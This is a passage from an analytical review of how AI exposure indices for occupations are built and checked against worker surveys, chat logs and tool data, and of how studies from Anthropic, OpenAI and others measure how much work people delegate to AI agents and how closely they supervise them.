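The 2026 rubric looks more suited to agents, because the AI it describes can make plans, fill in forms and send email. But it still treats the AI as a person's assistant. Its prompt tells the rating model to imagine a worker of average expertise using the AI, and in one example the worker approves messages before they go out. Webb's and Felten's indices compare technology with work and leave out who supervises the technology.

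Anthropic's measure comes closest to including autonomy, because automated use counts for up to twice as much as assistance. However, the formula counts all use through the Claude API as automated, on the grounds that companies tend to build it into their workflows. If the invoice agent ran through the API, its work would count as fully automated even if a clerk approved every posting. The government categories do not distinguish AI that replaces a person's effort from AI that adds to it.

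In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski and Lee (2025) had ChatGPT and Claude models assess tasks against five stages of AI, from traditional machine learning to agents. This can show which jobs become exposed only once AI can act on its own, but it still measures what AI can do rather than what people delegate to it.

### What evidence could settle

Timed trials could resolve much of the disagreement about labels. Researchers would draw a random sample of tasks on which the indices differ, have people who do those jobs complete them with and without AI, and measure time and quality. A few hundred tasks would be enough to estimate how often each index is wrong, though not to relabel the whole list. Mouchel and colleagues propose a cheaper, preregistered study in which people with experience of the occupations label randomly chosen disputed tasks. That would be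 a big improvement on current validation, but the labels would still be workers' predictions of time saved, not measurements.

E2 tasks are harder to test, because the software may not exist. Researchers would have to find companies that have built it, or wait.

Mouchel and colleagues call the weight on those tasks a choice that no data can settle, but data can narrow it a little once someone fixes a purpose and a date. An agency that wants to know what workers can do with AI today should use a weight near 0. A college planning a course for three years from now needs to know how many E2 tasks will become E1 by then. Of the tasks that GPT-4 labelled E2 in 2023, the calibrated index moved 18 percent to E1 in 2026 and 41 percent to E0. Those figures mix real progress with changes in the models and the rubric, but a team that kept its method fixed could turn such figures into a usable forecast.

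People still have to choose the purpose and the cutoff. With a high weight, a retraining programme will spend money on people whose jobs never change much, and with a low weight it will miss people whose jobs do. Timed trials can't show which mistake is worse.

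## Do exposure indices match observed use?

Timed trials would show whether an exposure score is right, but they are slow and expensive. In the meantime, researchers check the scores against worker reports, chat logs and the tools developers publish. This check is indirect because people may ignore a capable tool or use one that saves them little time.

### What workers report

In the St. Louis Fed survey, 45 percent of US workers used generative AI for their jobs by May 2026. Bick and colleagues compared the adoption rate in each occupation with six exposure scores. The squared correlation gives the share of the variation in adoption between occupations that a score explains. For the Eloundou index, they could also compare scores with adoption for individual work activities.

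| Exposure score | Correlation, occupations | Variation explained, occupations (%) | Variation explained, activities (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten and colleagues, 2021 | 0.73 | 52.9 | – |
| Eloundou, full weight on tasks that need extra software | 0.70 | 49.6 | 43.9 |
| Eloundou, half weight | 0.63 | 40.2 | 33.8 |
| Webb | 0.48 | 22.8 | – |
| Eloundou, no weight | 0.21 | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Suitability for machine learning, 2018 | 0.08 | 0.6 | – |

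Bick and colleagues give the range as 5 to 53 percent for occupations, excluding the 2018 score, and 7 to 44 percent for activities.

Felten's index predicts adoption best, perhaps partly because it is biased toward desk work and adoption is highest in computing, business and management jobs. An index with this bias could predict adoption without being right about any particular task.

A worker's exact occupation accounts for 17.6 percent of the variation in whether that worker uses AI, so no occupational score could explain more than that. Felten's score and the full-weight Eloundou score each account for between 8 and 9 percent, nearly half of that maximum. Much of the variation that occupation doesn't explain depends on the person. Among current users, those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for about 0.4 more activities than newer users in similar jobs. Bick and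 colleagues suggest that people learn to use AI on one task and then try it on others, although early adopters may simply be keener to use AI.

To find where the scores fail, they fitted a straight line from the full-weight Eloundou score to adoption. These are some of the occupations farthest from the line:

| Occupation | Predicted adoption (%) | Reported adoption (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54.0 | 7.6 |
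| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 61.0 | 16.8 |
| Tellers | 51.8 | 18.1 |
| Customer service representatives | 61.0 | 30.1 |
| Construction equipment operators | 19.5 | 60.7 |
| Computer and office machine repairers | 36.0 | 75.7 |
| Special education teachers | 38.6 | 70.9 |
| Chief executives | 52.4 | 79.7 |

Bick and colleagues explain the gaps between predicted and observed use with a model in which a worker uses AI for a task if the productivity gain outweighs the obstacles to adopting it. Some obstacles come from the task, such as confidentiality rules or fixed procedures. Others come from the worker, such as limited technical skills or little reason to work faster. Clerical workers may face both kinds. Many of the workers who use AI more than predicted have more freedom in how they do their jobs.

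The explanation is plausible, but the survey didn't measure these barriers. If few receptionists use AI, adoption figures alone can't show whether the index is right and privacy rules are stopping them, or the index is wrong about reception work.

Some of the gaps are also statistical artefacts. Four of the 20 occupations that Bick and colleagues list have a predicted rate of exactly 61.0 percent and none is higher, so 61 percent is probably the fitted line's value at maximum exposure. About 15 percent of occupations have adoption above 70 percent, and the line would under-predict all of them. The comparison also includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, where a reported rate of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 21 points. Such occupations tend to appear in a list of the largest gaps, so the figure for construction equipment operators may be partly due to chance.

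### Where developers build tools

The Eloundou scores also predict which occupations have tools for agents. Cohere compared the scores with the tools that passed its strict test, which requires a tool to carry out a whole O*NET task. Across the 178 occupations with enough matched tools to measure, exposure and tool coverage had a correlation of 0.54, so exposure explains about 29 percent of the variation in tool coverage. This is a respectable correlation for measures based on such different evidence, but the comparison leaves out the hundreds of occupations with few or no matched tools.

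Exposure did not predict whether tools matched the routine or the specialised tasks in a job. Cohere ranked each occupation's tasks from routine to specialised and recorded where the matched tools fell in that ranking. The correlation between exposure and this position was indistinguishable from zero. The amount of tooling did not predict the position any better.

The position matters because jobs with equal exposure can change in opposite ways. During computerisation, accounting clerks and inventory clerks had almost the same share of their work exposed, but wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Cohere attributes this to differences in the work that remained for people to do. A bookkeeper's remaining job needs more expertise if tools take over invoice matching and leave the disputes with suppliers, but less if they take over the disputes and leave the data entry.

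Averaged over all 178 occupations, the tools fell almost exactly midway between the routine and specialised ends of the range. They were closer to the specialised end in healthcare and computing, and near the routine end in legal, production and sales jobs. The healthcare result comes from only five occupations, compared with thirty for computing, so it could easily change with more data.

Cohere also compared the tools with the WORKBank ratings for 65 occupations. Experts' judgments of what AI could do predicted what developers had built, while workers' wishes about what to automate did not. Exposure scores are also judgments of feasibility, so this supports using them as a guide to which tools developers build. The result can't show whether anyone has adopted those tools, because a published tool may have no users.

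### The benchmark inside Anthropic's usage score

Chat logs seem to offer a more direct test, but the most prominent score based on them, Anthropic's observed exposure, already contains the 2023 Eloundou ratings. Massenkoff and McCrory designed it to measure the risk that AI displaces workers. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel and colleagues write out the formula, which for a single task amounts to:

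task score = (1 if the task has at least 100 work uses, otherwise 0) × (1 if its 2023 rating is at least 0.5, otherwise 0) × automation weight

The automation weight runs from 0.5 for assistance to 1 for full automation. An occupation's score is the average of its task scores, weighted by the time each task takes.

Suppose an occupation has four tasks that take equal time. The figures below are invented, but GPT-4 did rate maintaining a professional licence as unexposed.

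| Task | Work uses | 2023 rating | Automation weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maintaining a professional licence | 50,000 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Matching invoices | 150 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Drafting letters to clients | 5,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Summarising new regulations | 90 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The occupation scores 1.5 / 4, or 0.375. The most heavily used task contributes nothing because of a rating that GPT-4 gave in 2023, while a task with 150 uses gets the maximum score. Without the feasibility condition, the licence task and the occupation would each score 0.5. Uses beyond the first 100 do not affect a task's score.

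Dropping tasks rated 0 may do little harm to a score of displacement risk, because they account for only 3 percent of Claude usage and some of those conversations may be assigned to the wrong task. But the dropped tasks are the ones that could show that the benchmark is wrong, so the score can't serve as independent evidence for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* therefore calls the score a hybrid measure and leaves it out of the main analysis.

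In their November 2026 experiment, Mouchel and colleagues used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how much the condition makes the benchmark look better than it is. The AUC is the probability that an index rates a randomly chosen task with a positive usage score higher than a randomly chosen task with a score of zero, counting ties as half. An index that always rates the first task higher scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

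The benchmark scored 0.766 across 3,391 test tasks but only 0.543 among the 1,863 it rated feasible. The first figure is high almost entirely because all 257 test tasks with positive usage scores were rated feasible by construction. Of the 3,134 tasks with a usage score of zero, the benchmark rated 1,528 infeasible, so it was certain to rank every task with a positive score above those. If it had ranked the feasible tasks at random, it would still have scored (1,528 + 803) / 3,134, or 0.74.

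The seven newer models did better than the benchmark among the feasible tasks, with AUCs from 0.642 to 0.670 depending on the version of the index. The benchmark was at a disadvantage because its ratings take only three values and so often tie. But when Mouchel and colleagues rounded the newer scores to the same three values, the AUCs were still 0.598 to 0.639. The newer scores therefore separate used from unused tasks somewhat better, though far from reliably.

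The benchmark looks better against the unfiltered usage figures. Tasks that GPT-4 labeled as ones a language model could speed up on its own make up 13.5 percent of its ratings but 68 percent of Claude usage. The AUC doesn't account for usage volume, so the benchmark may be better at identifying the most heavily used tasks than at separating used tasks from unused ones. But the heavy use could also come from a few popular activities, such as programming, that any sensible rater would have marked as exposed.

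### Is usage a fair yardstick?

A mismatch between an exposure index and observed use is evidence against the index only if the usage data are reliable, and the sources of usage data disagree with one another. When Bick and colleagues compared their survey with the ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot logs, all six pairwise correlations among the four sources were below 0.4.

The sources agree more on how activities rank than on their shares. Rank correlations were 0.35 to 0.57 between the survey and the platforms, and 0.62 to 0.69 among the platforms. A single activity accounted for half or more of the squared disagreement between the survey and each platform, because classifiers put many chats into a few generic activities. A test of whether an index ranks activities correctly therefore depends less on the choice of platform than a test that uses the shares themselves.

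Grouping the activities into nine broad categories raised the correlation between ChatGPT and Claude to 0.94. Copilot's correlations with them stayed at 0.26 and 0.04, so confusion between similar activities can't explain all of its differences from them.

Even accurate chat shares wouldn't be adoption rates. An activity's share of chats depends on how many people do that work, what fraction of them use AI for it, and how many chats each use takes. Suppose 40 percent of the workforce writes schedules and a fifth of them use AI for it, while 5 percent analyses data and three fifths of them use AI for it. If each use takes one chat, there are 8 chats about scheduling for every 3 about data, although data workers are three times as likely to use AI. If each scheduling chat takes one message and each data chat takes ten, a count of messages gives 8 for scheduling and 30 for data. Both counts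 are accurate, but an exposure index that predicted adoption perfectly would match the chat count poorly.

Each platform also has its own users. Yin and Ogut found that no platform-based score had a rank correlation above 0.41 with the AI use workers reported in an earlier release of the St. Louis Fed data. *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor* (2026), which reconciles several exposure measures into one corrected score, reports a correlation of only 0.28 across 333 occupations, using the 2024 survey. These figures are much lower than the 0.73 for Felten's index, but they are not directly comparable with it because both studies used finer occupational codes and earlier survey data, which leaves fewer respondents per occupation and more noise.

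Each Claude dataset ranks occupations in nearly the same order as the one before, but 41.8 percent of occupations moved to a different quarter of the exposure ranking between the first dataset and the fifth, 14 months later. Yin and Ogut attribute much of this movement to product launches and pricing that brought in different users. Better models could also have changed what people do with Claude, and the data can't fully separate that effect from the change in users.

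A score of zero is especially hard to interpret. Anthropic had never observed Claude authorising drug refills, although it thinks the benchmark was right that a language model could speed up the task. Anthropic's score is also zero for occupations that employ 30 percent of US workers, including cooks and bartenders. In the survey, however, adoption was 5.3 percent among animal caretakers, the lowest of any occupation, and 11.3 percent among fast food and counter workers.

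Observed use of AI for a task doesn't prove that the task is exposed, either. The calibrated index from the November experiment rated 304 of the 1,288 tasks with positive usage scores as unexposed. Mouchel and colleagues found that most of these tasks include some drafting or documentation but consist mainly of other work. A nurse might use Claude to write up a procedure that AI can't perform, so the index could be right that AI wouldn't halve the time the whole task takes.

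The survey and the logs can also disagree because they record different users. In Anthropic's score, customer service representatives rank second and data entry keyers have 67 percent coverage. In the survey, only 30 percent of the representatives and 27 percent of the keyers used AI. Both sources could be accurate, because a company can have Claude answer customers on its support line without any representative using AI. That use would appear in the company's traffic but not in the representatives' survey answers. A survey of workers will tend to miss agents that run from company accounts for the same reason.

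Google's ATLAS report could help because it covers far more people than most sources. It includes use of Google's AI Mode, which has more than 1 billion monthly users, and the Gemini app, which has more than 900 million, as well as traffic from developers who build on Gemini. It records use in about 4,000 work tasks. Occupations with recorded use account for just over 88 percent of US employment, according to TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs*, compared with 70 percent for Anthropic's score. Different users probably explain part of the gap, but different thresholds and Anthropic's feasibility condition could too.

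Google and Anthropic also report different amounts of automation. In Axios' *Google* (2026), a Google economist says that fewer than 10 percent of Gemini interactions seem aimed at automating non-routine cognitive work, and the article notes that Anthropic reported more automation. Google has not published its data for individual tasks, so outsiders can't yet investigate these differences or test an exposure index on Gemini use.

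### What employment studies inherit

Studies of AI and employment usually compare workers in more and less exposed occupations. If the index puts the wrong jobs in the exposed group, researchers will attribute what happens to those jobs to AI. Yin and Ogut changed only the platform data behind the index, keeping the workers, controls and statistical method the same. The estimated effect on employment varied by a factor of 1.9. Replacing Claude's consumer records with its enterprise records changed the estimate from negative to positive, although the positive estimates were too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

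Exposed jobs also share traits other than exposure to AI. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate unemployment risk in 22 broad occupational groups, and existing scores to measure exposure. Risk in the most exposed groups began rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November, and then levelled off. The change followed interest rates closely. Once they allowed interest rates to affect exposed jobs differently from other jobs, the period after ChatGPT's release explained almost nothing more.

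The pattern held under several other exposure scores, including one based on Claude usage, but this adds limited support because most of the indices pick out similar office jobs. *Partial Identification* found a related problem in the pandemic, when employment in high-exposure occupations rose as professional work went remote. An exposure index can separate workers whom a downturn or a lockdown affects differently even if it measures AI's abilities badly, so a correlation with employment is poor evidence that the index is valid.

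### Pooled usage without a filter

The best test would pool usage across AI companies without first filtering it through an exposure index. Mouchel and colleagues propose using data from more than one platform to separate general adoption from what is specific to Claude. Each company would use the same classifier and task list to label its records, including its enterprise customers' traffic and its agents' work. It would then report a count for every task, regardless of the task's rating in the 2023 benchmark.

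The companies should add their counts before applying any privacy threshold. A task with 60 uses at each of three companies would fall below a threshold of 100 at each, but its total of 180 would pass. The companies should also label the same set of public conversations so that researchers could see how much the classifier's labels vary between companies. Researchers would then divide each count by the number of people whose jobs include the task, since a raw share depends on both adoption and how common the work is. They would still need surveys to find out who doesn't use AI.

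The most informative tasks would be those with heavy use and a rating of zero. People who do those jobs could read conversations that users agreed to share and judge whether the classifier chose the wrong task, AI helped with a minor part of it, or AI did most of the work. If most conversations were classification errors or minor help, these tasks would give little reason to doubt the benchmark, and Anthropic's condition would do little harm. If AI often did most of the work, the benchmark would be wrong about those tasks, and Anthropic's condition would have hidden the errors.

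If a task had a high exposure rating but no company used AI for it, the data couldn't show whether AI was unable to help or nobody had tried it. Timed trials would be worth the expense for such tasks.

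## Does a task label show how much was delegated?

Even a complete count of AI use for every task would not show how much of the work people delegated. Some researchers have tried to measure this by recording how people supervise agents, and others by adding a delegation score to a task map. Most of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of it concerns programming.

### Turns, approvals and interruptions

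Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, uses data from the company's public API and from Claude Code. Thousands of customers run their own agents through the API. Their requests aren't linked into sessions, so the researchers had Claude assess a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, each with its accompanying instructions and conversation history. Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, so the researchers could follow whole sessions there, but nearly all of those sessions were programming.

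Anthropic timed each turn in Claude Code, from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and changed little over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, but this reflects the most ambitious use rather than typical use. The longest turns had become somewhat shorter by mid-February. Anthropic suggests this was partly because the number of users had doubled since January, and partly because people had gone back from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

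Turn length depends on more than how much was delegated. A faster model finishes the same work in less time, and so does an agent that divides the work among subagents, which it starts and directs. Someone who lets an agent direct five others has probably delegated more, but the turn gets shorter.

Approvals are closer to what people mean by delegation. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with every action approved automatically in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Supervision therefore loosens with experience when measured by approvals but tightens when measured by interruptions. Anthropic's explanation is that people stop checking each step and start watching for trouble. That is plausible, but some of the change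 may come from users finding the setting that turns off step-by-step approval. Experienced users may also bring harder work, which needs more correction.

Some interruptions have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), but 17 percent of interruptions came from users who found Claude slow, stuck or excessive. Claude also limits its own autonomy. On the most complex tasks, it stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it.

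For the API, Claude judged whether a person was involved in each tool call. It found some involvement in 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 percent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic treats these figures as upper bounds. In a manual check, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement when there was none, for example when an agent was moderating a message that someone had written earlier.

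Errors like that could distort the gap in either direction. If Claude wrongly detects a person in a fifth of the calls that have none, whatever the task, the true figures are about 84 and 59 percent, and the true gap is wider than the measured one. But moderating a message is presumably a simple task, and if the errors are concentrated in simple tasks, part of the measured gap isn't real.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A low autonomy score means that the agent seems to be following explicit instructions, and a high one that it seems to be operating independently. The researchers didn't define the levels between, so a 7 means little more than that a call looked more independent than a 5. They then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores:

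| Group of tool calls | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Automated checks of system health | 8.0 | 1.1 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Retrieving patient records for users who ask | 3.2 | 4.4 |

The groups come from the calls themselves, and some of their names describe the supervision. For instance, the trading group is called "Autonomously execute cryptocurrency trades for profit generation". An O*NET statement about trading wouldn't include the word "autonomously". Anthropic also couldn't tell whether the trades were real or part of a test.

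Overall, 80 percent of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions. About 73 percent appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. These figures are reassuring, but the shares of agents or of jobs done may be very different from the shares of tool calls.

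### Counting calls or counting sessions

Suppose one agent makes 200 tool calls in a single programming session, while another handles ten customer service requests, each in its own session, with 4 calls each. Software then accounts for 200 of 240 calls, or 83 percent, but only 1 of 11 sessions, or 9 percent. Anthropic found that software engineering makes up nearly half of tool calls. It notes that its sample overrepresents work with long sequences of calls, so software's share of sessions is probably lower.

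Counting by session instead of by call changes the oversight figures just as much. If a programmer supervised the whole coding session and nobody supervised the customer service agent, a person would be involved in 83 percent of calls but only 9 percent of sessions. Figures for rare events are even more sensitive to the choice of unit. If sessions averaged 50 calls and none had more than one irreversible action, a rate of 0.8 percent of calls would mean that 40 percent of sessions included one.

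Human interventions per session can fall while the rate per turn rises, if sessions get shorter. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This drop does not necessarily conflict with the finding that experienced users interrupt more. For example, a 60-turn session with 9 percent of turns interrupted would have 5.4 interruptions, and a 30-turn session with 11 percent interrupted would have 3.3.

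The unit also affects the task labels. Claude Code splits a programming job into many small API requests, and Anthropic explains in its March 2026 Economic Index report that its classifier labels these as separate tasks. An afternoon's work on a program might therefore appear on the map as debugging, testing and writing documentation, with no sign that a single instruction started all three.

An agent's share of AI output also depends on whether it is measured for a whole group or averaged across people. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compared how much text ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, generated for engineers whose employers have OpenAI accounts. Codex produced 88.3 percent of the engineers' combined output, but its share for the average engineer was only 26.8 percent, because those who use Codex generate far more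 text than the rest. For legal staff, the figures were 17.6 and 1.9 percent, so Codex produced about a sixth of their combined text but a much smaller share for most of them.

### Automation and autonomy scores on task maps

The Anthropic Economic Index, the series of reports that began with Handa and colleagues' map, attaches two kinds of delegation label to O*NET tasks. The older one describes the pattern of interaction in a conversation:

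- **Automation:** the user gives Claude a task and Claude completes it with little back-and-forth (directive), or the user hands over a task and returns feedback as needed (feedback loop).
- **Augmentation:** the user asks for information (learning), works on something together with Claude (task iteration), or asks for comments on their own work (validation).

Anthropic's public dashboard presents automation and augmentation as people's preference to delegate to Claude or collaborate with it, and Anthropic's observed exposure score gives automated use more weight. But if a user asks Claude to "edit this email" and then to "make it more casual", the exchange counts as automation because it is a feedback loop, even though the user reads every draft.

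The shares on Claude.ai, the chat product, have moved in both directions:

| Month | Augmentation (%) | Automation (%) | Directive only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 56 | 41 | 27 |
| August 2025 | 47 | 49 | 39 |
| November 2025 | 52 | 45 | 32 |

In August, people appeared to be quickly learning to hand over whole tasks, but much of that change had reversed three months later. Anthropic's January 2026 report suggests that new features, such as persistent memory, encouraged people to collaborate. Anthropic had also started labelling with a newer Claude model, though it had found that such switches usually have modest effects.

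The January report added a second label, a score from 1 to 5 for how much decision-making the user leaves to Claude. In the report's example, a request to translate a paragraph into French counts as automation because Claude does it in one go, but it involves little autonomy because there is little to decide. Conversely, a user might go back and forth with Claude twenty times over a computer game, which would count as augmentation even though Claude may have made most of the design choices.

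The automation and autonomy labels can give opposite answers about where people delegate most. Three quarters of API records counted as automation, compared with less than half of Claude.ai conversations, but Claude.ai users gave Claude more autonomy on average. Between November 2025 and February 2026, augmentation on Claude.ai increased slightly, and autonomy also rose.

The high automation share for the API may also be partly an artefact of how the data is classified. Because requests arrive separately, the classifier gets one input and one output, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange. A single pair can't contain much back-and-forth, so it is likely to look directive. Anthropic reported in March that automation in the API data had dropped sharply. Claude Code had grown to a large share of that traffic by then, so the drop could easily reflect a change in which products use the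 API.

Anthropic compared its new classifiers, including the one that scores autonomy, with a human researcher's judgements on a small set of conversations that users had submitted as feedback. It calls the results directionally accurate but not exact. Even if the score were exact, a task's average would hide differences between conversations. Requests about developing software and requests about managing everyday life both averaged about 3.5, close to the average for all conversations. According to the January report, a "debugging" task could mean fixing a small error in one function or reorganising an entire codebase. The February study found that people are much less involved in complex work than in simple work, so a single debugging label covers sessions with very different amounts of supervision.

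The clearest evidence of how much a task label shows about delegation comes from Anthropic's *economic index june 2026 report* (2026), which sorted conversations by what Claude produced, such as a document, a script or an explanation. It compared autonomy scores on Claude Code with those on chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work. Claude Code scored higher for 26 of 31 types of output, and 0.37 points higher on average. About a third of that gap arose because people use the products to make different things, and the rest because people delegated more on Claude Code when doing the same tasks.

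People ask for similar blog posts in chat, Cowork and Claude Code, and a task map would give them all the same label. But the median chat or Cowork conversation that produces a post has 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session has a single human prompt. Claude Code users also gave Claude 0.26 points more autonomy than chat and Cowork users did when both used Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, so their choice of stronger models doesn't fully explain the difference.

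A gap of 0.37 on a five-point scale is fairly small. More basically, the score largely measures how many choices the work involves, since it was highest for apps, games and presentations and lowest for translations and calculations. An agent that translated a company's contracts every night and sent them to customers, with nobody supervising it, would probably score low.

Experience with Claude also has different effects in different products. On Claude.ai, Anthropic found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were much less likely than newer users to hand over tasks through directive requests. On Claude Code, experienced users approve actions automatically more often. A researcher who applied one product's delegation rate to the same O*NET tasks in the other could be wrong even about whether delegation rises or falls with experience.

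### Autonomy as a score on benchmarks

Researchers can also add autonomy to a task map by testing what agents can do. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (March 2026) does this for benchmark problems mapped to O*NET. Software divides the record of an agent's work into meaningful steps, such as editing the layout of a slide. The task's complexity is the number of the smallest steps. The agent's autonomy is the highest level of complexity at which its success rate reaches a chosen threshold.

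Suppose an agent has these invented success rates:

| Steps in the task | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate (%) | 92 | 85 | 74 | 81 | 60 |

With a threshold of 80 percent, the agent's autonomy level is 4, even though it fails more than a quarter of three-step tasks. Raising the threshold to 90 percent lowers the level to 1. The dip at three steps is plausible, because the study found that agents struggled to find information and coordinate with others, particularly on simpler tasks. The complexity scale is also approximate. A language model rated the higher-level task as more complex in 82.6 percent of comparisons between neighbouring levels.

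The measure is meant to help people decide what to delegate. If an agent is unlikely to complete a programming task at the required success rate, the method recommends dividing the task into smaller ones and delegating those. That could be useful to a firm, but the level measures what an agent can do, not how much people delegate to it. The level also depends on which problems benchmark designers have written. Outside computing, business and office work, most benchmark tasks had six steps or fewer, so a low level in law might only mean that nobody has tested agents on longer legal work.

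Anthropic's February study compares real use with one such score. Claude's turns lasted about 42 minutes at the 99.9th percentile, while METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. METR's figure measures how long a person would need, and Anthropic's measures how long Claude runs, so an agent that finished a five-hour job in 40 minutes would fit both. Anthropic acknowledges that the two aren't directly comparable, so the gap is weak evidence that people give agents less autonomy than they could handle.

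### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) examines what users delegated in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, run by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session, sorted them into planning (what to do and what counts as finished) and execution (which files to change and what code to write), and credited each one to the user or to Claude. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions and 20 percent of the execution decisions.

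Measuring planning and execution decisions separately describes delegation better than a single score, because a person can give up control of one and keep control of the other. The study also counted the actions Claude took before the user's next prompt, which averaged about 10. The average was about eight when users made more than 80 percent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when Claude made more than 80 percent of the planning decisions.

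The agent did more per prompt when the user seemed to understand the task better. Claude rated this understanding using signs such as how precise the instructions were. In novice sessions, a prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with about 12 actions and 3,200 words in expert sessions. The gap appeared within every kind of work the study distinguished, such as building software, fixing it or analysing data. So even a correct label for the kind of work leaves out the user's expertise, which can more than double how much an agent does on one instruction.

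The study's figures depend on one model's reading of long transcripts. Its classifiers agreed with a stronger reference model on most sessions, and more than 90 percent of the sessions labelled as writing or changing code had code changes in the automatic records. Those records can confirm that Claude edited a file, but they can't show whose idea the edit was. Anthropic says the sessions may be too long and complex for human labels to settle such questions.

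### Longer runs, more agents and more waiting

Later figures are much larger than the run times from early 2026. Johnston and colleagues added up how long Codex worked for each user in a day, counting simultaneous agents separately. On June 11, 2026, the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of Codex work. Employees at the 99th percentile had recently averaged about 71 hours a day, equivalent to three agents running around the clock, and that figure had risen by nearly 88 percent since early April. About two thirds of customers with company accounts never ran two agents at once during the week studied, while 28.6 percent of OpenAI's staff ran five or more at some point.

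The tasks also grew. A classifier estimated how long each request would take an experienced person without AI. The share of individual Codex users who sent at least one request estimated at more than eight hours rose from 2.1 percent in December 2025 to 25.6 percent by May 2026. Part of that increase could come from people sending more requests. If one request in 200 is that large, about 5 percent of people who send 10 requests will send a large one, compared with about 22 percent of people who send 50. Sending more requests probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because it is so steep, but the share of users isn't enough to separate the two effects.

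Johnston and colleagues argue that counts of users and messages will become less informative, and suggest tracking task size, run time, parallel agents, reusable instructions (called skills) and output. These measures would show how much work people give to agents, but not who approved what. The growing use of skills also makes prompt counts harder to interpret. The share of active Codex users who invoked a skill rose from 5.4 percent to 26.6 percent between March 1 and June 11. A session with a single prompt may rely on a detailed company procedure, so few prompts don't necessarily mean little human direction.

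Codex's task categories avoid one problem with O*NET labels because the classifier sorts requests by the outcome the user asked for, not the tools the agent used. If a lawyer's agent writes a script to pull dates out of leases, the request should count as document work instead of programming. But OpenAI's categories lack the links to occupations and wages that made O*NET attractive.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reported in October that by August, agents working interactively with employees logged six hours for every hour employees worked. That ratio excludes agents that run entirely on their own, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news summary of the study. Including them, agents' hours had already passed employees' hours in March.

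A session's length does not show how independently the agent worked, however. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, writes that 80 percent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for a person. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, a software engineer's commentary on the same study, notes that agents spend more time waiting for people than working. An eight-hour session may therefore contain one hour of work and seven hours in which the agent could do nothing without permission. Johnston and colleagues remove gaps longer than 30 minutes from their run times for this reason, but a 20-minute wait for an answer mid-turn would apparently still count as work.

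The shortage of attention also means that a human in the loop may not be checking the agent's work. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write. Most presumably don't read it all, and a record of their approvals would look the same either way.

### What the label and the logs leave out

The direct measures fill some of the gaps in an O*NET label, though usually for one company's products:

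| Feature of the deployment | Closest published measure | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who approves an action | Automatic approval rates in Claude Code | Whether the person who approved it had read it |
| Whether anyone can undo it | 0.8% of sampled API calls appear irreversible | The share of sessions or jobs affected, and whether the action was real |
| Subagents | Codex counts agents running in parallel | Which agent gave the instructions, and whether a person saw them |
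| Scheduled work | Agent hours at Anthropic, summarised in the press | Oversight of such work at other firms |
| Review after the agent finishes | None | Checks inside the customer's own systems |

Scheduled work is the most serious omission, because people are least likely to be watching the agents that do it. The study of 400,000 Claude Code sessions excluded non-interactive use, which Anthropic describes as a substantial share of activity, and the Codex run times excluded batch jobs. The finding that people make 70 percent of planning decisions applies to sessions with a person present, and it would be a mistake to extend it to an invoice agent that runs overnight on a schedule.

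Subagents create a different problem for the classifiers. When one agent directs another, its instructions appear where a user's message normally would. A classifier looking at one tool call could mistake those instructions for a person's, which would raise the measured rate of human involvement even though actual involvement had declined. Anthropic's check found that its classifier makes this general kind of mistake, but the study doesn't report how often subagents cause it.

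An agent can look more autonomous than it is when records leave out human review. If an agent drafted 300 payments without stopping and a finance manager checked them all before the bank sent any money, the API records would show a long run with no person involved.

### What domain shares are good for

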